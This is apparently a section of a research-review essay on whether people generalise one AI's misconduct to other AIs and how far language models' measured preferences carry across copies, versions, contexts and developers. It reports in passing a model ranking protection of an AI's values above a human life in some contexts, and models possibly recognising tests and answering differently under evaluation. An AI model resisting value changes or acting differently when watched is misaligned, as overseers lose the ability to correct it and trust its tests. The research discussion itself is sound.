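|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (Study 1) | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 | 1.90 | 63% |
| Human assistants (Study 1) | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 | 2.63 | 31% |
| All AIs (Study 2) | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 | 2.79 | 39% |
| All humans (Study 2) | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 | 2.88 | 3% |

In the first study, sabotage made participants expect worse conduct from both groups, and the difference in spillover was not statistically significant (p = .07). This doesn't show that spillover was equal, because the standard errors are compatible with anything from no difference to a difference of about three quarters of a point. Participants also generalised about twice as much from the chatbot as from the human, relative to how much they changed their minds about the assistant itself.

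In the second study, spillover to AIs was almost as large as in the first, while spillover to humans nearly vanished. Manoli and colleagues conclude that people judge AIs more harshly as a group when one of them misbehaves. Ratings did change more for AIs than for humans, but participants who read about an AI saboteur still expected less immorality from AIs (3.61) than other participants expected from humans after reading about ordinary human work (4.05).

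The researchers also asked participants how much moral concern each group deserves. After the sabotage, ratings for AIs fell from 4.28 to 3.65 and those for humans from 6.59 to 6.34. Manoli and colleagues report that the drop for humans was not significant, but it is more than three times the standard error implied by their figures. One human's misconduct may therefore have slightly worsened participants' view of humans in general.

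The second study changed three things at once. It widened the groups from assistants to all AIs and all humans, gave the assistant a name, and had each participant rate both groups. Any of these could have reduced spillover between humans. Widening the group seems the most likely cause, because one personal assistant's dishonesty is stronger evidence about personal assistants than about humanity. Changing one thing at a time could test this. Manoli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism.

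### Whether people think AIs are all alike

Both groups of researchers suggest that people see AIs as an *out-group*, a group they don't belong to, and that people see the members of an out-group as alike. Quattrone and Jones (1980) tested the second idea in *The perception of variability within in-groups and out-groups*, with students at Princeton and Rutgers, two rival American universities. The students watched someone from one of the universities make a choice, for instance between types of music, and estimated how many others there would make the same choice. They generalised more from a student at the other university than from one at their own, mainly when they had no strong expectations about the group beforehand.

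Longoni and colleagues have some evidence that people see algorithms as a separate group whose members are alike. When 300 people rated how far various agents belonged to the same group as themselves, algorithms averaged 1.86 out of 7 and humans 5.34. In the study of unemployment benefits, 502 participants rated algorithms as more alike than clerks (5.60 against 4.46). Statistically, these similarity ratings accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point difference in expected errors. But participants rated similarity after predicting errors, so some may have called the algorithms alike to be consistent with their predictions.

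The difference in perceived similarity between algorithms and clerks, with an effect size of 0.96, is also surprisingly large for an out-group effect, which is small on average between human groups. Guinote et al. (2002) call the out-group effect "consistent, although not universal", and report that members of powerful groups behave more variably than members of less powerful ones, so people who see a difference between groups may be partly right. *They're All the Same!... but for Several Different Reasons* (Rubin and Badea, 2012) also lists a group's real variability among the influences on how varied people think it is. Participants might think that algorithms are alike because software is easy to copy, whether or not they see algorithms as an out-group.

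Comparing algorithms with human out-groups would help distinguish these explanations. If out-group status is the cause, Americans should generalise from one foreign official to others about as readily as they do from one algorithm to others. If they generalise much more from the algorithm, something about machines must be the cause.

People could also generalise more from one AI than from one human without thinking that AIs are alike. The out-group explanation concerns σ², the variance between members. But in the normal model described earlier, how far an observer should generalise from one member also depends on τ², the observer's uncertainty about the group's average. People have dealt with humans all their lives, so one more dishonest person should hardly change their view of humanity. They may know much less about how AIs usually behave, in which case one dishonest AI should change their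 view of AIs more.

For example, suppose an observer thinks that AIs differ from one another as much as humans do, with σ² equal to 1 for both. If τ² is 1 for AIs and 0.05 for humans, he should extend 50% of what he learns about one AI to AIs in general, but only about 5% of what he learns about one human to humans in general. The shares in the last column of the previous table correspond to these percentages, so we can't tell from them whether participants thought AIs were alike or were just unsure what to expect of AIs.

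Manoli and colleagues also suggest that people have too little experience with AIs to have stable expectations. The note about different contractors supports the other explanation, since participants learned from it that algorithms vary but not how well they perform on average. Both explanations could be partly right.

### Makers, versions and experience

The note also suggests that people might generalise less if they knew two systems had different makers. To test this properly, an experimenter would name the makers without adding that their systems have little in common. The experimenter could also compare how much people generalise between two versions of one product with how much they generalise between two competing products.

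Longoni and colleagues compared algorithms with people and brands by having 299 participants read about a failure by one of the three. The expected errors were 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. This doesn't settle how people treat brands of AI, because participants thought that people had made most of the brand's decisions, so they were probably not thinking of a company's AI.

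Experience with several AI systems could make people generalise from one system to others either less or more. A user who sees two chatbots give very different answers learns that chatbots vary, and should generalise less from a third. A user whose chatbots all make the same mistake should generalise more. In both cases, the user also learns more about how chatbots behave on average, which makes any single incident less informative.

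The test of AI knowledge didn't measure this kind of experience, and Longoni and colleagues point out that it left out everyday use of assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They also published their studies before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so their participants had probably had fewer chances to compare systems than people have now. In Manoli and colleagues' first study, 27% of participants said they used AI or robotic devices at work.

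Good experiences with one AI system can also spill over to others. An earlier review of research on moral spillover, by Manoli and Pauketat, describes a 2010 study by Stafford and colleagues in which friendly contact with one robot improved people's attitudes to all robots. In another study, just imagining a friendly interaction made people more willing to interact with other robots. Manoli and Pauketat caution that such experiments have been small and covered few types of AI.

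The type of failure may matter too. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a paper's abstract, which reports that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, and that they infer too much about an AI's performance on other tasks when it fails at something easy for people. The experiments covered generalisation across tasks, not across AIs. But someone who generalises in both ways could see one chatbot fail to count the letters in a word and conclude that a different company's chatbot can't be trusted with algebra.

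None of these experiments measured whether people generalise an AI's preferences. Longoni and colleagues asked about errors, which mostly reflect ability, while Manoli and colleagues asked about immoral conduct. A person might expect all chatbots to be bad at arithmetic without expecting them all to like the same poems. Earlier experiments found that preschoolers generalise labels, functions and rules more readily than preferences. How far people generalise an AI's errors or misconduct is therefore a poor guide to how far adults would generalise its tastes.

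Quattrone and Jones's method could directly measure how much people generalise from one chatbot to others. One group would watch a chatbot repeatedly choose to write about the sea over cities, then estimate how many other chatbots would do the same. A second group would make the estimate without seeing any choices, to show what people expect beforehand. A third group would watch a human writer make the same choices, then estimate how many other writers would do the same.

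## What one AI system's preferences show about another's

If one chatbot keeps choosing to write about the sea, how far an observer can generalise to another chatbot depends on what the two have in common. The second may be a copy of the same program, a newer version or a rival company's product. The observer also needs to know whether the first chatbot has a stable preference, since a single answer may be due to chance.

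### Whether language models have preferences

A *language model*, the kind of program behind a chatbot, writes by choosing each word at random, weighted by how likely it calculates each possible word to be, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A language model has a preference if it makes the same choice when someone repeats the question, rewords it or swaps the order of the options. This definition concerns only behaviour and doesn't require the model to feel anything.

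Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models choices between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 and receiving a ceramic coffee mug. The model had to answer "A" or "B". Each pair came up 20 times, ten times in each order, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, of which each model compared about 9,000. The researchers then looked for utilities that would explain the answers:

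P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ is the area under the normal curve to the left of a value. The formula works much like the choice rule used for the squirrel. If μₓ exceeds μᵧ by 1 and both σs are 1, the model picks x 76% of the time.

If a model's choices have no consistent order, utilities fitted to some of them won't predict the rest. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and these predicted 92.0% of its choices between pairs left out of the fitting. Utilities fitted to a simulated chooser that answered at random predicted 50.3%. The researchers also counted *cycles*, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z, but z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the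 largest models had cycles in fewer than 1%. Smaller models were much less consistent, and the researchers conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

These results show that a large model's answers fit a single ranking, but not that the ranking is the model's own in any deeper sense, because the model could be reproducing a similar one from its training texts. Almost all the people who wrote those texts would also choose the $5,000 over a mug.

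There is also evidence that models' judgements are less stable than this. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each question five times, with the randomness turned down. Both models answered consistently in mathematics, but when predicting which emoji belonged with a tweet, they changed their answers between runs on more than half of the questions. This is weak evidence about the models' own preferences, because the emoji task requires a guess about the person who wrote the tweet.

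A more serious problem is that a model's stated values may not predict how it applies them. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, asked eight models how important values such as privacy and safety were in medicine, banking, marketing and streaming. They then had the models rank software requirements based on six of these values by priority. A value's rank was the same in both tasks in 17.7% of cases and differed by no more than two places in about 78%, compared with about 17% and 67% for two random rankings of six items.

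Mazeika and colleagues found some connection between models' choices and their other behaviour. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, named that option only 36.6% of the time. A model's simple choices can therefore be stable enough to predict more choices of the same type without reliably predicting how it behaves in a task.

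### Copies of one model

AI systems can resemble each other much more closely than people can. Two copies of a model have the same *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. If they also receive the same instructions and the same question, only random sampling can make their answers differ. The following table lists what the systems share in each comparison an observer might make.

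| Systems compared | Likely shared causes |
|---|---|
| Two copies in one context | Weights, instructions and task |
| Two copies in different contexts | Weights |
| Successive versions | Much of the training text, raters, written specifications, sometimes a common starting model |
| One developer's other models | Much of the training text, raters, specifications, sometimes one model's outputs as training data for another |
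| Different developers' models | Public text from the web, similar raters and safety rules, text that other models wrote |

*Raters* are the annotators described earlier, and a *written specification* is a developer's description of how its models should behave.

There is strong evidence that two copies of a model have similar preferences in the same context, as long as the model is large enough. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which country has better "vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. They also tested whether changing the amount of randomness altered the rankings of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. The change was statistically significant in 8 of 150 comparisons, or 5%, which is about what chance alone would produce at the usual threshold. Rewording the questions had a significant effect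 in 3 of 30.

Yamani and colleagues tested how stable models' choices are by having 23 models pick the five most important of 12 values, 50 times each, with the options in random order. Eight models were stable enough for the full set of tests. When the researchers replaced the names of the values with synonyms, seven of these eight still chose the same five overall. But some of the smallest models chose almost at random. One answer from such a model is a poor guide to its next, so even a perfect copy of it would be little help in predicting its choices.

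### The same model at a different task

A model has the same weights whatever it is writing, and Trhlik and colleagues tested whether its preferences also stay the same. They put each choice in one of five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, or no stated task. The model could reason for a few hundred words before choosing.

Context made far more difference than randomness or rewording. In 37% of 300 comparisons, each testing one model on one trait in two contexts, the model's ranking of the countries changed significantly. This happened in 40% of comparisons for subjective traits and 31% for the two factual ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably the most capable of the five models, changed its rankings in 33 of 60 comparisons, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, in 15. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but it would be a mistake to assume that a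 more coherent model is also less sensitive to context.

A second experiment used 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, the powers of AI, world events and the model's own survival. The rankings seem much more stable in this experiment. The correlation between a model's rankings in any two contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But an average of 60.8% of outcomes per model changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

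The correlation can stay high even if outcomes in the middle of the list move around, because the extreme outcomes barely move. Preventing a death stays above receiving a dollar, and nuclear war stays near the bottom. In a list of 50 items, a correlation of 0.96 allows a typical movement of about four places. The average movement in the experiment was 2.5 places.

These shifts matter more when the outcomes being compared are similar in value. In the school context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog context and for none in the other three contexts. A test that used only news articles would not have shown this preference.

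*Exchange rates* between outcomes were less stable than rankings. An exchange rate is the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, each measured from a baseline of no change. It shows, for example, how much money a model treats as equal to a human life. The highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest for the median pair of outcomes, and nearly twice the lowest for money against human life.

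These ratios probably overstate the effect of context a little, because the highest of five noisy estimates will exceed the lowest even if the true value hasn't changed. A ratio can also change a lot when the utility in its denominator is close to zero, which may explain why it varied more than 38-fold for the most extreme 5% of pairs. The rates based on large sums of money mostly avoid this second problem, but they still varied about twofold.

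A model's answer may change because its preference has changed or because it is estimating what readers of a Reddit post or a school essay expect. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these explanations. The difference hardly matters for predicting what another copy will do when writing a school essay, but it matters a great deal for predicting what a copy will do on a task nobody has tested.

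### An invented example

Context can mislead an observer who compares two models, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model's score for each outcome is the sum of three independent parts. The first is specific to the model and the same in every context, with a variance of 1 across outcomes. The second is specific to the context and the same for all models, with a variance of 3. The third is sampling noise, with a variance of 0.5. The total variance is 4.5, and the correlation between two sets of scores is the variance they share divided by this total.

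| Comparison | Shared variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One model tested twice in one context | 4 | 0.89 |
| Two models in one context | 3 | 0.67 |
| One model in two contexts | 1 | 0.22 |
| Two models in two contexts | 0 | 0 |

The two models have no values in common, but an observer who tests both in one context finds a correlation of 0.67 and may conclude that their values are similar. All of the agreement comes from the context. The observer could better predict how the first model will write a school essay by watching the second model write one than by watching the first write a news article.

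Testing each model in several contexts and averaging the scores reduces this problem. With five contexts, the correlation between the two models falls to 0.35. The correlation between one model's average and its own average in five new contexts is 0.59, so a model's average is now better predicted by its own average in other contexts than by the other model's average.

Real models show this kind of context effect. All five models in the country experiment favoured countries of the Global South more than usual in the video blog context, and countries of the Global North more than usual when no task was stated. On subjective traits, the gap between the two groups' average ranks moved by an average of 1.9 places across the contexts.

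The example leaves out the ranking that nearly all models share in every context, which puts, for instance, a cure for a disease above a nuclear war. If this ranking adds a fourth part with a variance of 20, the correlation is 0.94 for two models in one context, 0.86 for one model in two contexts, and 0.82 for two models in two contexts. All three correlations are high, although the models' own parts are still unrelated. To learn whether two models share a preference, an observer should leave out questions on which nearly all models agree, or subtract the average answer to each question before comparing the models.

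Researchers could estimate the real variances from the data that Trhlik and colleagues have released. Five models each faced the same choices many times in the same five contexts, which lets researchers separate the effects of model, context and chance.

### Successive versions

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Later stages turn it into an assistant. These include *instruction tuning* on examples of good answers and training on raters' comparisons of answers. A new version can start from the same pre-trained model as the old one and still behave differently because the later stages have changed.

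In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) compared models on 144 personality traits, such as "structured" and "poetic". They told a model to adopt one of two traits in its answer without saying which. Another language model, GLM-4.5 Air, then judged which trait the first model had adopted. After 10,256 tests per model, the researchers ranked the traits by *Elo score*, a chess rating that rises more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

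The main comparison covered one model from each of nine developers, and another compared OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with the older GPT-4o. In the table below, the typical gap is the root-mean-square difference between a trait's ranks in the two models, which can be calculated from the correlation.

| Models compared | Rank correlation | Typical gap, out of 144 places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 (most alike of 36 pairs) | 0.906 | 18 |
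| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | 0.831 | 24 |
| Average of 36 pairs from different developers | 0.763 | 29 |
| Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini (least alike) | 0.636 | 35 |
| Two random rankings | 0 | 59 |

The preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 are more alike than those of the average pair of models from different developers, so an older version is useful evidence about a newer one. GPT-5.1 is even closer to one competitor's model, but that pair is the most similar of 36, so it isn't typical of models from different developers.

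Some traits changed rank considerably. "Poetic" fell from 29th to 124th, while "patient" rose from 79th to 17th. Krishna and colleagues think the two models very likely started from the same pre-trained model. If so, later training caused these changes.

An experiment by Mazeika and colleagues shows more directly that later training can change a model's preferences. They simulated an assembly of American citizens, using profiles drawn from census data, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on choices held out for testing. The original and retrained models had the same pre-training, yet they often made different choices.

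Different developers' models don't always change in the same direction from one version to the next. Yamani and colleagues compared models' answers with those of a sample representative of the US population and a sample of AI practitioners. OpenAI's o1 models tended to agree more with practitioners and less with the public, while Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models showed the opposite trend. We therefore can't assume that one developer's models will change in the same way as another's have.

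### One developer's models

Models from one developer are a little like members of a household, with many experiences in common but also some of their own. A regression could show how much their shared background matters. Zhang and colleagues collected suitable data by giving 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They put each question in 625 different situations, which makes about 150,000 queries per model. From the answers they calculated a score for each of ten values, such as power, tradition and security. They then specified this regression for a model's score on each value when there is no added situation:

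score = β₀ + β₁ log(size) + β₂ (instruction tuning) + β₃ (family) + error

Size is the number of weights in the model. The second term indicates whether the model has had instruction tuning, and the third indicates its *family*, a developer's line of related models such as Llama or Qwen. A large family effect would mean one member's values help predict another's, even after accounting for size and training stage.

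The paper gives no estimates for any of these coefficients, so it doesn't answer the question. It reports that a model explains 60% of the variance on average, but that model also includes the effects of context and step-by-step reasoning. The regression also assumes that instruction tuning moves a given value by the same amount in every family, whereas Zhang and colleagues report that the direction of the change depended on the family. In Alibaba's Qwen models, instruction tuning mostly moved values towards the human average, while in early Llama models it moved them in a quite different direction. A single coefficient could average such opposite effects to nearly zero.

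Their other results suggest that a model's family sometimes matters. They sorted about 95,000 human survey respondents into five profiles and matched each model to the closest one. Six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, were all closest to the rarest profile, which combines a taste for excitement with high scores for power and independence. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, two Anthropic models with the same version number, were closest to different profiles.

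Yamani and colleagues found high correlations between models' ratings of the importance of values, both within and across model families. They began with 23 models, but this comparison covers only the eight with the most stable answers. Only two of the 28 pairs among those eight are from the same family (the two Gemini models and the two o1 models). Selecting stable models may have raised the correlations, because noisy answers would have lowered them. Yamani and colleagues conclude that size, family or release order alone is not enough to predict a model's values.

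Researchers sometimes assume, without testing it, that models in the same family are similar. To save money, Krishna and colleagues used small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of larger ones such as Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning that models in one family have similar abilities and make similar errors. That may be true of abilities, but models in a family could be similarly good at arithmetic and still differ in how poetic they are.

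### Different developers' models

Models from different developers have similar preferences. In the study of personality traits, all nine models favoured traits that suit an assistant, such as "systematic" and "precise", over creative ones, and ranked "foolish" and "sycophantic" among their bottom 15. They differed most over traits in the middle of the list, such as "poetic" and "playful". Models from Alibaba, Mistral and xAI leaned more towards creative traits than the other models did.

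Averaging the ranks produces some of this pattern. A trait can have an average rank close to 1 only if every model puts it near the top, so disagreement will always look smaller at the ends of a list than in the middle. Using a single judge may also have made the models look more alike. If GLM-4.5 Air detects a structured answer more easily than a nostalgic one, "structured" will gain points whichever model is tested. In the invented example, this bias would be part of the context effect, because it comes from the test and is common to all models.

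Mazeika and colleagues report that models' utilities become more similar as the models grow, and that this holds across developers. They measured similarity by the angle between the models' utility vectors. They hypothesise that the models converge because their pre-training texts overlap.

Lower measurement noise in larger models could produce the same trend. Random variation in two models' measured utilities hides some of the similarity between them. Suppose the true correlation between two models' utilities is 0.9. If half of the variance in each model's measurements is noise, the observed correlation will be 0.45. If only 5% is noise, it will be 0.86. Since large models answer more consistently than small ones, they could appear to converge even if size had no effect on their underlying preferences. A researcher could check this by measuring each model's utilities in two separate rounds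 of questions, using the correlation between rounds to estimate the noise, and correcting for it.

Even real convergence could have several causes. Besides similar training texts, Krishna and colleagues list overlapping groups of raters with shared cultural assumptions and similar safety constraints. They didn't test these causes separately, which would be hard to do with finished products because companies that share one of them tend to share the others.

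Some indirect evidence suggests that the people who build and rate models influence the models' values. All eight models that Yamani and colleagues examined closely chose fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability as the five most important values. AI practitioners chose the same five, while the US public chose performance instead of fairness. This is consistent with developers and raters influencing the models, but the models may simply have been trained on a great deal of what practitioners write about AI ethics.

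The developer's country is a less reliable guide. In the experiment on countries, models from France, China and the United States (Claude Sonnet 4.6) all leaned towards the Global South on subjective traits. But an earlier audit found that another American model, GPT-4o mini, favoured the Global North. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers asked, because the audit's questions did not state a task, and all five models shifted towards the Global North when no task was stated.

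### What carries over from people

Researchers can test an AI model far more thoroughly than a person, because a copy in a fresh conversation has no memory of earlier answers. They can ask the same question thousands of times and measure precisely how often the model makes each choice. That may be all the evidence they need to predict how another copy will choose in the same task.

A thousand answers from one model don't show how much models differ. To learn that, an observer has to test several models, preferably ones whose preferences have few causes in common. Of twelve closed-source models whose profiles Zhang and colleagues list, nine were closest to the same human profile. Those nine included all six of OpenAI's models but only three of the six from other developers, so they are weaker evidence of a broad consensus than nine unrelated models would be.

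Models from different companies aren't independent either. By the earlier formula for correlated demonstrators, nine models with an average correlation of 0.763 provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones. As with the children at the nursery, this reduction in evidence matters for predicting an AI system trained on different texts by different methods, but much less for predicting a tenth model trained similarly.

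Researchers can overlook this problem when they use models as judges. Zhang and colleagues used a majority vote of five models from four developers to decide which of the ten values each survey question measured, and treated unanimity as a sign of high confidence. All five models assigned a question about the importance of friends to "stimulation", which means excitement and novelty, and to "conformity". Neither seems an obvious match for friendship. If the models learned the same odd association from similar texts, their unanimous vote is little better evidence than one model's vote. The study also measured the values of some of these five models.

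Observers have to choose a reference class for models as they do for people, and the best choice again depends on the preference. An AI's liking for poetic language seems to depend a great deal on its version and later training, but observers can use almost any large model to predict its preference for saving lives over receiving money. The context can be as useful as the developer's name. This is roughly true of people too, who write differently in a school essay and on Reddit. But observers usually assume that a person's underlying tastes stay the same when her tone changes, and they need to test that assumption for a model.

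Testing can also change what a model does. In the utility experiment, asking a question without any task produced some of the most unusual rankings, second only to the Reddit context, so leaving out the task does not make a test neutral. When Zhang and colleagues told models to think step by step, the average score for hedonism rose by 0.056 and that for achievement by 0.047, on a scale from 0 to 1. These shifts are small, but reasoning also made the models about 13% more sensitive to situations involving risk and less sensitive to the other kinds of situation.

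A model's preferences may also depend on who is asking. Trhlik and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report in which the preferences of its model Claude Mythos Preview shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. A model could respond differently to a researcher presenting a list of forced choices than to someone who needs help with an essay. If several models have learned to recognise such tests from similar training data, they may agree closely on the tests but much less in ordinary use. An observer could check this by comparing the choices models make during real work for users with their answers to direct questions.
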